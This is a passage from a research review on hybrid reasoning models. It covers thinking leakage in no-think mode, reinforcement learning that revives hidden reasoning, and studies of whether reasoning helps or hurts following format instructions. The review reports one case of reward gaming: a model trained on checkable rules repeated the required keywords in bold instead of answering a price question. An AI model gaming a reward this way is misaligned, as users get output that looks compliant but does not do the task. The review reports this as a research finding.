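To answer part of this objection, the same researchers trained three models from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 80,000 mathematics examples for each. They trained one only on reasoning traces with their answers, another only on direct answers, and the third, a hybrid, on a mixture of about five traces to four direct answers.

On MATH500, the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens, wrote no reflection words and scored 53.1%. The hybrid in no-think mode averaged 2,971 tokens, wrote 64,622 reflection words and scored 77.4%. All three models have the same base, so this gap isn't due to a difference between model generations. Training on reasoning traces can evidently make a model reason even in no-think mode.

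The hybrid was trained on only about 36,000 direct answers, compared with 80,000 for the direct-answer model, which may explain some of the gap between them. These runs also don't show how much of Qwen3-8B's extra length is leakage. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote 646 reflection words on MATH500, about a hundredth of the experimental hybrid's total, so Alibaba's training separated the modes much better than this simple mixture did.

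The AIME results of the matched runs are unreliable. For what appears to be the same hybrid model in no-think mode, the paper reports 5% with 854 tokens in one table and 23.3% with 5,744 tokens in another. The first pair of figures is identical to the result of a different training run, so it is probably a copying error.

### Four training choices that reduce leakage

The researchers next varied the training data to find out what keeps no-think answers short. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500. Before this training, the model scored 75.0% and averaged 609 tokens.

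| Change in the training | No-think length, tokens | No-think score, % |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1 → 63.9 |
| Different questions for the two modes instead of the same ones (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
| Twice as many direct answers as traces instead of roughly equal numbers (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2 → 66.8 |
| Traces alone first, then the mixture, instead of the mixture throughout (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2 → 51.9 |

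More training data had the largest effect on length, but it shortened answers much more in mathematics, the only subject in that data, than in other subjects. On GPQA's science questions, no-think answers shrank only from 5,503 tokens to 4,583, still almost five times as long as the original model's.

Using different questions for each mode produced shorter no-think answers, which is surprising given that NVIDIA deliberately used the same prompts in both modes. The effect was almost absent in Llama-3.1-8B, so it may not be general.

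Going from two direct answers per trace to four did not shorten no-think answers on MATH500 any further. The AIME score with thinking on fell steadily as the share of direct answers rose, from 31.3% when they made up a third of the examples to 20.6% when they made up four-fifths.

Training on traces first also follows the Qwen team's order. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that when both kinds of example are mixed together, the long traces dominate and the model doesn't properly learn to be brief.

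The final recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains on traces first. It uses the same questions for both modes because using each question in only one mode would have left less data. Compared with the 80,000-example mixture, no-think answers on MATH500 shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the count of reflection words fell from 5,917 to 522. The score stayed at about 63%. The larger data set alone cut the length to 776 tokens, about three-fifths of the total reduction.

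The paper's conclusion that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes holds for MATH500 but not for the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On those questions, the no-think score dropped from 81.0% to 60.6% as the answers became half as long, while the original model scored 66.3%. Much of the hybrid's no-think accuracy had evidently come from the reasoning that the recipe removed.

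*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by the same lead researcher, describes /no_think in released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. It concludes that better training doesn't fully separate the modes and proposes changing the architecture instead, so that the tag selects a fixed route through the network for the whole response.

### How reinforcement learning brings the reasoning back

Leakage can also grow after a model has learned to use its thinking switch. Some researchers train hybrid models further with thinking switched off, hoping to make quick answers more accurate. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with three sizes of Qwen3, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to math problems.

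On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's no-think score rose from 17% to 43%. But its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflection words per response rose from 1.3 to 13. With thinking on, the original model scored 74%.

Perhaps the model had learned new ways to solve problems. It might also have begun to use its existing thinking habits outside the trace. To find out, Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the effect of the training. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change that training made to them, the exaggerated model has the weights

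$$W_0 + c\,\Delta W, \qquad c > 1.$$

At $c = 3$, the model wrote the marker that closes a reasoning trace in 51% of its no-think responses, although the template had already closed the trace and the reward didn't depend on the marker. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 no-think responses. The marker typically appeared about nine-tenths of the way through the response, as it does in thinking mode. The score peaked at 72%, below the 74% that the original model achieved with thinking on. These results suggest that training pushed the model towards a mode it already had.

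Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such a gain depends on the leaked thinking. They averaged a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in each mode, then subtracted the no-think average from the thinking average to get a direction from no-think towards thinking. Further training in no-think mode usually moved a model along this direction.

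Cancelling that movement while the trained models were answering removed between 42% and 79% of the gain in accuracy in nine trained versions of three models. Cancelling the same amount of movement in a random direction changed almost nothing, so the loss wasn't just general damage to the model. Only these nine of the fifteen trained versions had both improved and moved towards thinking, so the range doesn't describe every attempt at this kind of training.

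The reward probably causes the drift. When a model tries the same problem several times, training strengthens the attempts that reach the right answer. Zhu and colleagues found that these favoured responses resembled thinking more than the others did. A check for markers, like the one NVIDIA used for Ultra's "off" mode, wouldn't prevent this. A model's no-think score can therefore improve between releases because the model has started to reason at length again.

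### Asking for the answer alone

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give an answer without showing any working, as an application might need. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Their basic prompt asked for the final answer in a box and did not request step-by-step reasoning, so it avoids the ambiguity in the earlier judge test.

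GPT-5.5 judged whether the text contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five people checked a sample of 600 responses and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of responses with visible reasoning when thinking was off, or at its minimum for Gemini.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
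|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open | 99.7 | 62.0 |

Turning thinking off stopped nearly all reasoning on yes-or-no questions but had almost no effect on open ones. Even with an explicit ban on reasoning, 62% of answers to open questions contained it.

But the open questions were all mathematics problems, so the rows differ in subject as well as type of answer. To separate the two effects, Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of numerical questions in all three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B. With thinking off, the model reasoned visibly in 37% of responses when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose from options and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. Proposing an answer clearly reduces visible reasoning, but listing options hardly does. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same model reasoned in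 4% of its answers in the humanities and 60% in science and mathematics. The need to calculate therefore seems to matter at least as much as the form of the question.

On open questions, the explicit ban on reasoning raised the share of bare answers from almost none to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Scores on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions changed much less.

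In an even stricter test, the researchers prefilled the reply with "The answer is" and an opened answer box, so the model had to answer immediately. For the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open questions but only from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions. So in no-think mode, most of these models' accuracy on open questions depends on the working they write in the answer.

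With thinking turned off, adding "Think step by step" also made most models reason visibly again, even on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and still gave mostly bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Developers who turn thinking off to save money may therefore want to check their system prompts for a leftover instruction of this kind.

These tests cover only visible text. A commercial model that returns a bare answer may still have reasoned where the researchers couldn't see it.

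### Skipping the trace with a prefill

The collapse under a prefilled answer box seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did surprisingly well when they skipped its trace, a method they called NoThinking. The results differ because an open answer box leaves room for little except the answer, while a closed dummy trace still lets the model write a reply of any length.

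One of their examples is an AIME problem about logarithms. With normal thinking, the model wrote 6,099 tokens. After the dummy trace, it wrote 373, including a derivation that begins with the rule for the logarithm of a power. So NoThinking cuts out the long search for a solution but leaves a short written argument.

The example prompts also differed in wording. The thinking prompt told the model to think carefully and reason step by step, while the NoThinking prompt asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process". At least in this example, NoThinking combined a prefill with a request not to think, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

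When neither method had a token limit, a single NoThinking attempt was less accurate than thinking on most of the benchmarks. The exceptions were MiniF2F and ProofNet, two sets of theorems to prove in a formal language, where NoThinking did about as well while using less than a third of the tokens. Ma and colleagues can't explain why. The theorems weren't easy, since OpenAI's o1 solved only 30% of MiniF2F.

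### Equal token budgets

Thinking had used far more tokens in those comparisons, so the researchers also gave both methods similar token budgets. They measured the average length of NoThinking's replies and stopped the thinking runs slightly below that length.

With a limit of about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. A model that normally reasons for thousands of tokens is often still working on the problem after 700, when the software forces it to guess. NoThinking had usually finished its short solution by then, so the gap doesn't mean that thinking made the model worse at mathematics. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again on single attempts.

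On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, however, thinking did better on single attempts even with a small budget, probably because the dummy trace had hardly shortened the replies.

This experiment matters for products with a tight cap on output. If the cap is too low for a full reasoning trace, switching thinking off may give better answers than cutting the trace short.

### Several attempts at the same problem

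NoThinking became more competitive when the model could try each problem several times. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. The researchers averaged pass@$k$ over all problems.

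Without a token limit, NoThinking caught up with thinking on every benchmark at the largest $k$ tested, which was between 16 and 64. With a budget of about 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt, but NoThinking did better with two or more. NoThinking's answers weren't more varied on average, but their variety was more consistent across problems. The researchers think this consistency may help but accept that it doesn't fully explain the result.

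A high pass@$k$ is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. For formal proofs, a program can check each attempt. On MiniF2F, several NoThinking attempts solved 36.4% of the problems, compared with 34.8% for one attempt with full thinking. Together, the NoThinking attempts used about a quarter as many tokens, and because they ran at the same time, the wait was less than a sixth as long.

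For ordinary mathematics problems, the researchers chose the final answer by a vote across attempts, giving more weight to those in which the model was more confident. With a limit of 2,400 tokens per attempt, NoThinking scored 85.0% on AMC 2023 and thinking scored 77.5%. On AIME 2024, with a limit of 3,500 tokens, the scores were 50.0% and 46.7%. These sets have only 40 and 30 problems, so NoThinking's leads were three problems and one problem.

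### Instructions about how to reason

Some instructions leave thinking on but try to control its form. A user might want to read the trace in French or keep it short to save money. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. The model got the sum right, but the first sentence of its trace discussed the limit and exceeded it.

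The benchmark has 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with one rule for the reasoning trace. The rule is one of six types: the trace must be in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, be in JSON, use only capital letters or contain no commas. Software checks whether the trace complies.

In a second condition, the researchers kept the same questions and rules but asked the models to write their reasoning between two tags in the main response and apply the rule there. The comparison is fair because both conditions apply the rule to reasoning and differ mainly in where the model writes it.

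Six openly available reasoning models followed the rule an average of 57.3% of the time in the main response and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning trace. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 did best in the main response, at 78.7%, but followed the rule in its trace only 25.0% of the time. None of the six models ever produced a trace in JSON or in capital letters, although gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON rule 75% of the time when it applied to the main response.

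Even 15.6% probably overstates how often the rule influenced the trace, since a model can comply by accident. For example, 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score almost 27% on them. All six models scored above 27%, and DeepSeek-R1 followed every language instruction.

The word limit has a similar problem. Kwon and colleagues set it so that a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's normal traces would already be short enough, so that model could score about 20% while ignoring the limit completely. The other models usually write longer traces, so they would meet the limit by chance less often.

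The models' failure to follow instructions in their reasoning more likely comes from training than from confusion about which part of their output counts as reasoning. When the researchers named the markers that open and close the reasoning trace for three models, compliance didn't change significantly. A training recipe like DeepSeek-R1's doesn't score the content of the trace, so it gives a model little reason to apply a user's rules there.

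Compliance in the trace was also lower on harder sets of questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78 across models, but each model's correlation was calculated from only five sets. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.10 once the researchers controlled for trace length.

### Two attempts to improve compliance

Kwon and colleagues first tried feedback. When a trace broke its rule, they told the model it had done so, showed it the old trace and asked the question again. Compliance rose by about 17 percentage points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Much of the gain came from the word limit, and the researchers note that models often wrote less the second time because they were responding to the earlier conversation. A shorter second trace may therefore have met the limit incidentally.

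They also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on traces they rewrote to follow the rules. After training on 238 examples, its compliance rose from 11% to 27% and its answer accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

All six models date from 2025. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude because they couldn't read the full reasoning traces. For the models they tested, a word limit in the prompt is a poor way to control the length of reasoning, and a thinking budget enforced by software is more dependable.

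## Benchmark comparisons of reasoning and format adherence

Kwon and colleagues found that models mostly ignore format rules for their reasoning traces, but many users only need the final answer to follow their instructions. Two papers from May 2025 reported that reasoning makes answers follow instructions less well. An earlier study had found that models trained to think follow instructions better. The studies disagree largely because they produced the reasoning in different ways.

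### Step-by-step prompts

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench. For IFEval, they used the loose instruction-level score. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with linked requirements, such as a condition that determines which of two tasks to do. A reply that fails one requirement also fails every requirement that depends on it.

Thirteen of the models were run twice. In the first run, each model was given only the instruction. In the second, the prompt also told it to think step by step about the constraints, writing its thinking after "THINK:" and its answer after "ANSWER:". This is a plain request to think, and most of these models had no trained thinking mode. The table shows their IFEval scores in percent.

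| Model | Instruction only | Step-by-step prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | −7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | −8.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | +3.4 |
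| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | −5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 13.7 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | −5.8 |

Scores fell by 5.6 points on average, and only Mixtral improved. On ComplexBench, every model's score fell, by 0.1 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 10 points for Llama-3.2-1B. The two distilled models reason by default, so their rows show the difference between ordinary reasoning and reasoning plus an extra request.

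The remaining two models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1. Claude scored 90.2 on IFEval with thinking and 90.6 without. R1 scored 83.3, against 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a trace. On ComplexBench, the gaps were 0.8 and 0.1 points. The Claude comparison is fairer because R1 and V3 also differ in their training, and Claude's loss is close to zero. Llama-3-8B's 16-point drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a thinking switch.

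### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping a reply in quotation marks, and with rules that go against normal writing habits, like using the letter q six times. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ends with an exact phrase containing a phone number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed without thinking because it added a full stop after the number. When thinking was on, its reasoning included the rule that nothing could follow the number, and it left the full stop out.

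Reasoning tended to hurt when a model planned its content and overlooked a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add seemingly useful content, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be only in another language.

Two of the paper's examples of harm are less convincing. In one, the prompt bans commas but asks the model to repeat the entire request, including an instruction that contains a comma. Claude left out that instruction when thinking was off but copied it when thinking was on, so it failed because two rules nearly contradict each other.

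In the other example, Claude wrote a haiku in Italian after thinking. The poem met all three rules, but Li and colleagues marked it as breaking the ban on commas because the reasoning contained commas. They say they based their scores on the answer, but it's unclear how often they also counted the reasoning. Claude's whole loss on IFEval amounts to about two prompts, so a few such cases could explain it.

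### Attention to the words of a rule

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how strongly models attend to the rules while writing an answer. When a language model produces a token, each layer assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The higher a token's weight, the more the layer draws on it.

The measurement has four steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in the prompt that state a rule. Their positions form the set $C$.
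2. The model answers once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning.
3. For each layer $l$ and each token $t$ of the answer, the researchers average the attention weights over the layer's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). This gives a weight $a_j^{(l,t)}$ for every earlier position $j$. They then average over the rule words and over the set $A$ of answer tokens:

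$$\bar\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

4. They subtract the result for the reasoned answer from the result for the direct one:

$$\Delta\beta^{(l)} = \bar\beta^{(l)}_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta^{(l)}_{\text{reasoned}}.$$

A positive difference means that the rule words received less attention after reasoning. The difference was positive in most cases for the two small models whose results the paper plots, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, attention to these words fell more when reasoning made the answer worse than when it improved the answer, especially in the early and middle layers.

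Attention to the rule almost inevitably falls after a reasoning trace, because the trace adds tokens that also receive attention. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly. Each prompt token gets 1% of the attention at the start of a direct answer, but only 0.25% after a 300-token trace. Attention to the rule has dropped by three-quarters, even though the model still weights every token equally. The trace may also restate the rule, and the measure doesn't count attention to that copy.

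The difference between helpful and harmful cases is better evidence, because both include a reasoning trace. But it is only a correlation, and a difficult prompt could cause both low attention and a broken rule. A stronger test would increase attention to the rule words and check whether the model then follows the rule. The length of the reasoning is probably not the cause in these experiments, since its correlation with the effect of reasoning on the score was between −0.18 and 0.15 for every model.

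The measure also cannot distinguish a model that misses a rule from one that notices the rule but breaks it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, separates these failures by checking whether the model identifies the right instructions in its trace before violating them in its answer. Claude's comma is a failure of the second kind, because Claude had written in its trace that the answer should avoid commas.

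### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy. They added worked examples to the prompt, each with corrected reasoning and a correct answer. They used self-reflection, in which the model checked its reasoned answer against every rule and revised it if necessary. They let the model decide from the instruction alone whether to reason. They also trained a separate classifier for each model to make that decision. The table summarises the IFEval results for the 13 models, with averages calculated from the paper's scores.

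| Method | Average score | Models that beat their step-by-step score | Models that beat their direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 12 | – |
| Step-by-step prompt | 58.2 | – | 1 |
| Worked examples | 49.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Self-reflection | 62.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Model decides | 57.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Trained classifier | 63.1 | 11 | 3 |

On average, none of the remedies beat leaving out the step-by-step prompt. The paper calls the classifier the most consistent method, but it mostly restores the scores models had without that prompt. It also needs training data for each model, and its scores come from only half of the prompts because the other half was used to train it.

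Self-reflection raised some models above their direct scores, Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6 to 74.3 and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2 to 88.3. However, self-reflection gives the model a second attempt, and Li and colleagues didn't allow one for direct answers. The gain may therefore come from checking the answer rather than from the original reasoning.

Worked examples sharply lowered the Llama models' scores, to 44.5 for the 70B version. When models could choose whether to reason, they did so too often. Three Llama models got scores identical to those with the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that they reasoned every time.

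The ranking of methods changed on ComplexBench. Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.8 when answering directly and 60.2 with step-by-step reasoning. Self-reflection raised the reasoning score only to 61.9, while letting the model decide whether to reason gave 66.7 and letting a classifier decide gave 67.8.

### Maths problems with format rules

The second paper from May 2025, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested models built to reason. It introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems that range from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions. Each problem comes with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language, a ban on commas or an exact closing sentence. For example, a problem might ask for a proof in lower case that ends with "Any other questions?". The benchmark scores correctness and rule-following separately.

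Qwen3-14B, the best of 23 models, followed every rule on only 50.7% of the math problems. Qwen3-32B did so on 43.8%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Adding rules also made most models worse at math. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without rules and 64.3% with them, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.9% to 31.7%.

Across all 23 models, the correlation between solving math problems without rules and following every rule is about 0.77, so models that were better at math were usually also better at following instructions. Comparing the models with each other therefore doesn't show the trade-off between reasoning ability and instruction following that Fu and colleagues conclude exists.

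The paper also reports that models rarely solved a problem and obeyed all its rules at once, but this would happen even if the two were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 32% of the problems with rules and obeyed every rule in 17% of them, so it would do both in about 5% by chance.

Training experiments give better evidence for a trade-off. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions with long traces, then applied reinforcement learning. Its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of MathIF problems on which it obeyed every rule fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this share to 10.5%, or to 14.5% with a small extra reward for using the thinking markers. The cause may be the narrow training data rather than the act of reasoning. The same may be true of Llama-Nemotron Super, whose IFEval score dropped in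 both modes after fine-tuning on reasoning data.

### Longer traces and repeated rules

Fu and colleagues found that three models broke more rules in answers with longer reasoning traces. But models also followed fewer rules on hard problems, which tend to produce long traces, so this doesn't show that longer traces cause the violations.

The researchers forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to think for longer by inserting the word "Wait" each time it tried to end its trace. As the number of insertions rose from two to eight, the share of individual rules that the model obeyed fell steadily. The problems were the same each time, so difficulty can't explain the decline. But the test covered only one small model and 90 easy problems, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished isn't the same as letting it choose to think longer.

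In another experiment, they trained the same model with different limits on reply length. Replies over the limit earned no reward.

| Training | Obeyed every rule, % | Obeyed individual rules, % | Average maths score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| Limit of 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
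| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

Longer limits generally improved mathematical performance but slightly reduced instruction following. The number of problems on which responses followed every instruction fell from 80 out of 420 at the shortest limit to 60 at the longest.

Fu and colleagues suspect that a long reasoning trace puts too much distance between the rules and the answer. To test this, they inserted "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the rules. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its maths score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that share rose from 17.1% to 21.7% and the maths score fell from 31.7% to 22.4%.

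This simple change produced a large gain for Qwen3-32B, but it doesn't prove that distance was the problem, because repeating a rule also emphasises it. The software repeated the rules without the maths question, which may have drawn the model away from the mathematics. Repeating both would show whether following the rules better has to reduce accuracy.

### Training a model to think about instructions

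*Thinking LLMs* (2024), which predates both papers, reported the contrary result. Researchers at Meta and two universities started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked it to write down its thoughts before each response. For every instruction, they sampled eight outputs and had a judge model score the responses without seeing the thoughts. They then trained the model to prefer the best output, including its thoughts, over the worst. This made thoughts that led to good responses more likely, without anyone specifying what a good thought looks like.

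The researchers trained a second copy of the model in the same way but without thoughts. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred each version's replies to those of a reference model.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, % | Arena-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answer | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Original, prompted to think | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained without thoughts | 48.4 | 33.0 |
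| Trained with thoughts | 52.5 | 37.3 |

Prompting the original model to think lowered its performance, as Li and colleagues also found later. After one round of training, the thinking version scored 31.0 on AlpacaEval and the direct version scored 37.6, but the thinking version was ahead from the second round. Most of the improvement came from the preference training, and thinking added about four points.

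AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure whether a judge likes the whole reply, so they barely test whether it follows rules about commas or word limits. The thinking model also became worse at school mathematics, perhaps because only 2.2% of its training instructions were about mathematics.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of format rules, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* because they believed developers had overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of rule. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of rule, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

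Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran a larger version of the *Thinking LLMs* experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on real user requests, with and without thinking. In their main results, thinking improved the average chat score in all six pairs, by 3 to 8 points. Its effect on IFBench ranged from −2.1 to +3.1 points, a difference of at most nine prompts. Training for pleasing replies lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score from 28.2 to 20.1 with thinking and 17.0 without, so thinking made up for only part of the loss in format adherence.

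In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), Tencent's UTU Team directly rewarded a model for following instructions. Programs checked rules about wording and format, and a language model judged requirements such as tone. The team discarded prompts on which the best reply with reasoning scored below the worst reply without it. It also trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's replies and added maths problems to the training data.

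Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 50.6 across seven instruction-following benchmarks with direct answers, 38.8 with a step-by-step prompt and 62.4 after training. The 7B version scored 72.6, 68.3 and 73.4, so training recovered what the step-by-step prompt had lost and added only 0.8 points. On IFEval alone, both trained models scored slightly below their original direct scores. The study didn't include a version trained on the same rewards without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

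The UTU Team reports an IFEval score of 60.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about twice the 30.9 reported in *When Thinking Fails*. A gap this large probably comes from differences in how the two groups ran the model or separated its reasoning trace from its answer. This is another reason to be cautious about the results for distilled models in *When Thinking Fails*.

Rewarding a model for following format rules can make its answers worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, to satisfy checkable rules, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords in bold without addressing the problem. With an added reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30.

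### Why both findings can be true

These studies used the same words for different treatments. The table sets some of their results side by side.

| What the researchers compared | Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, with a step-by-step prompt | IFEval | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| The same model, prompted to write thoughts | AlpacaEval | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built-in thinking | IFEval | 90.6 | 90.2 |
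| Llama-3-8B, after matched training | AlpacaEval | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after matched training | IFBench | 21.1 | 22.1 |

Prompting alone makes a model write reasoning that its developer never trained it to use. The UTU Team found that models prompted to think step by step often only paraphrased the instruction. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning averaged 80 tokens before training and 299 after. A paraphrase that short can leave out a rule and add no useful plan.

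Distilled reasoning models learn to write long traces, but often from data that is mostly mathematics and code, where a comma or a missing closing phrase doesn't matter. Training on instructions instead rewards thoughts that lead to better replies. But if the reward measures general quality, that will improve while format adherence may barely change.

### Results from 2026

Newer results don't support a fixed trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a model that gained 36 points on competition mathematics and 16 on English IFEval in the same round of training, although some of its other instruction-following scores fell. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to reason through complex instructions and improved both their instruction following and mathematics.

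Reasoning models now also lead at following format rules. When IFBench appeared in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 at medium effort led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

General ability doesn't guarantee a high score on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, noted in May that Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54% and 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77%, although it tied with Opus 4.7 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that training for coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. These rankings compare different models, so they can't show how any one model would score with thinking off.

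Comparisons of the same model with and without thinking still find some losses. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, which resemble some of IFEval's more exacting rules. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on most tasks. On IFEval, Senthil Kumar found small net losses from thinking in Qwen3 but a net gain in Hunyuan.

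## Experiments that switch thinking on and off in the same model

An average score can change little even when many individual results change. When Senthil Kumar turned thinking on in five sizes of Qwen3, the strict prompt-level IFEval score fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail.

The table gives the results for both model families. "Helped" is the percentage of prompts that a model passed only with thinking on, and "hurt" is the percentage it passed only with thinking off.

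| Model | Score, off | Score, on | Change | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
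| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

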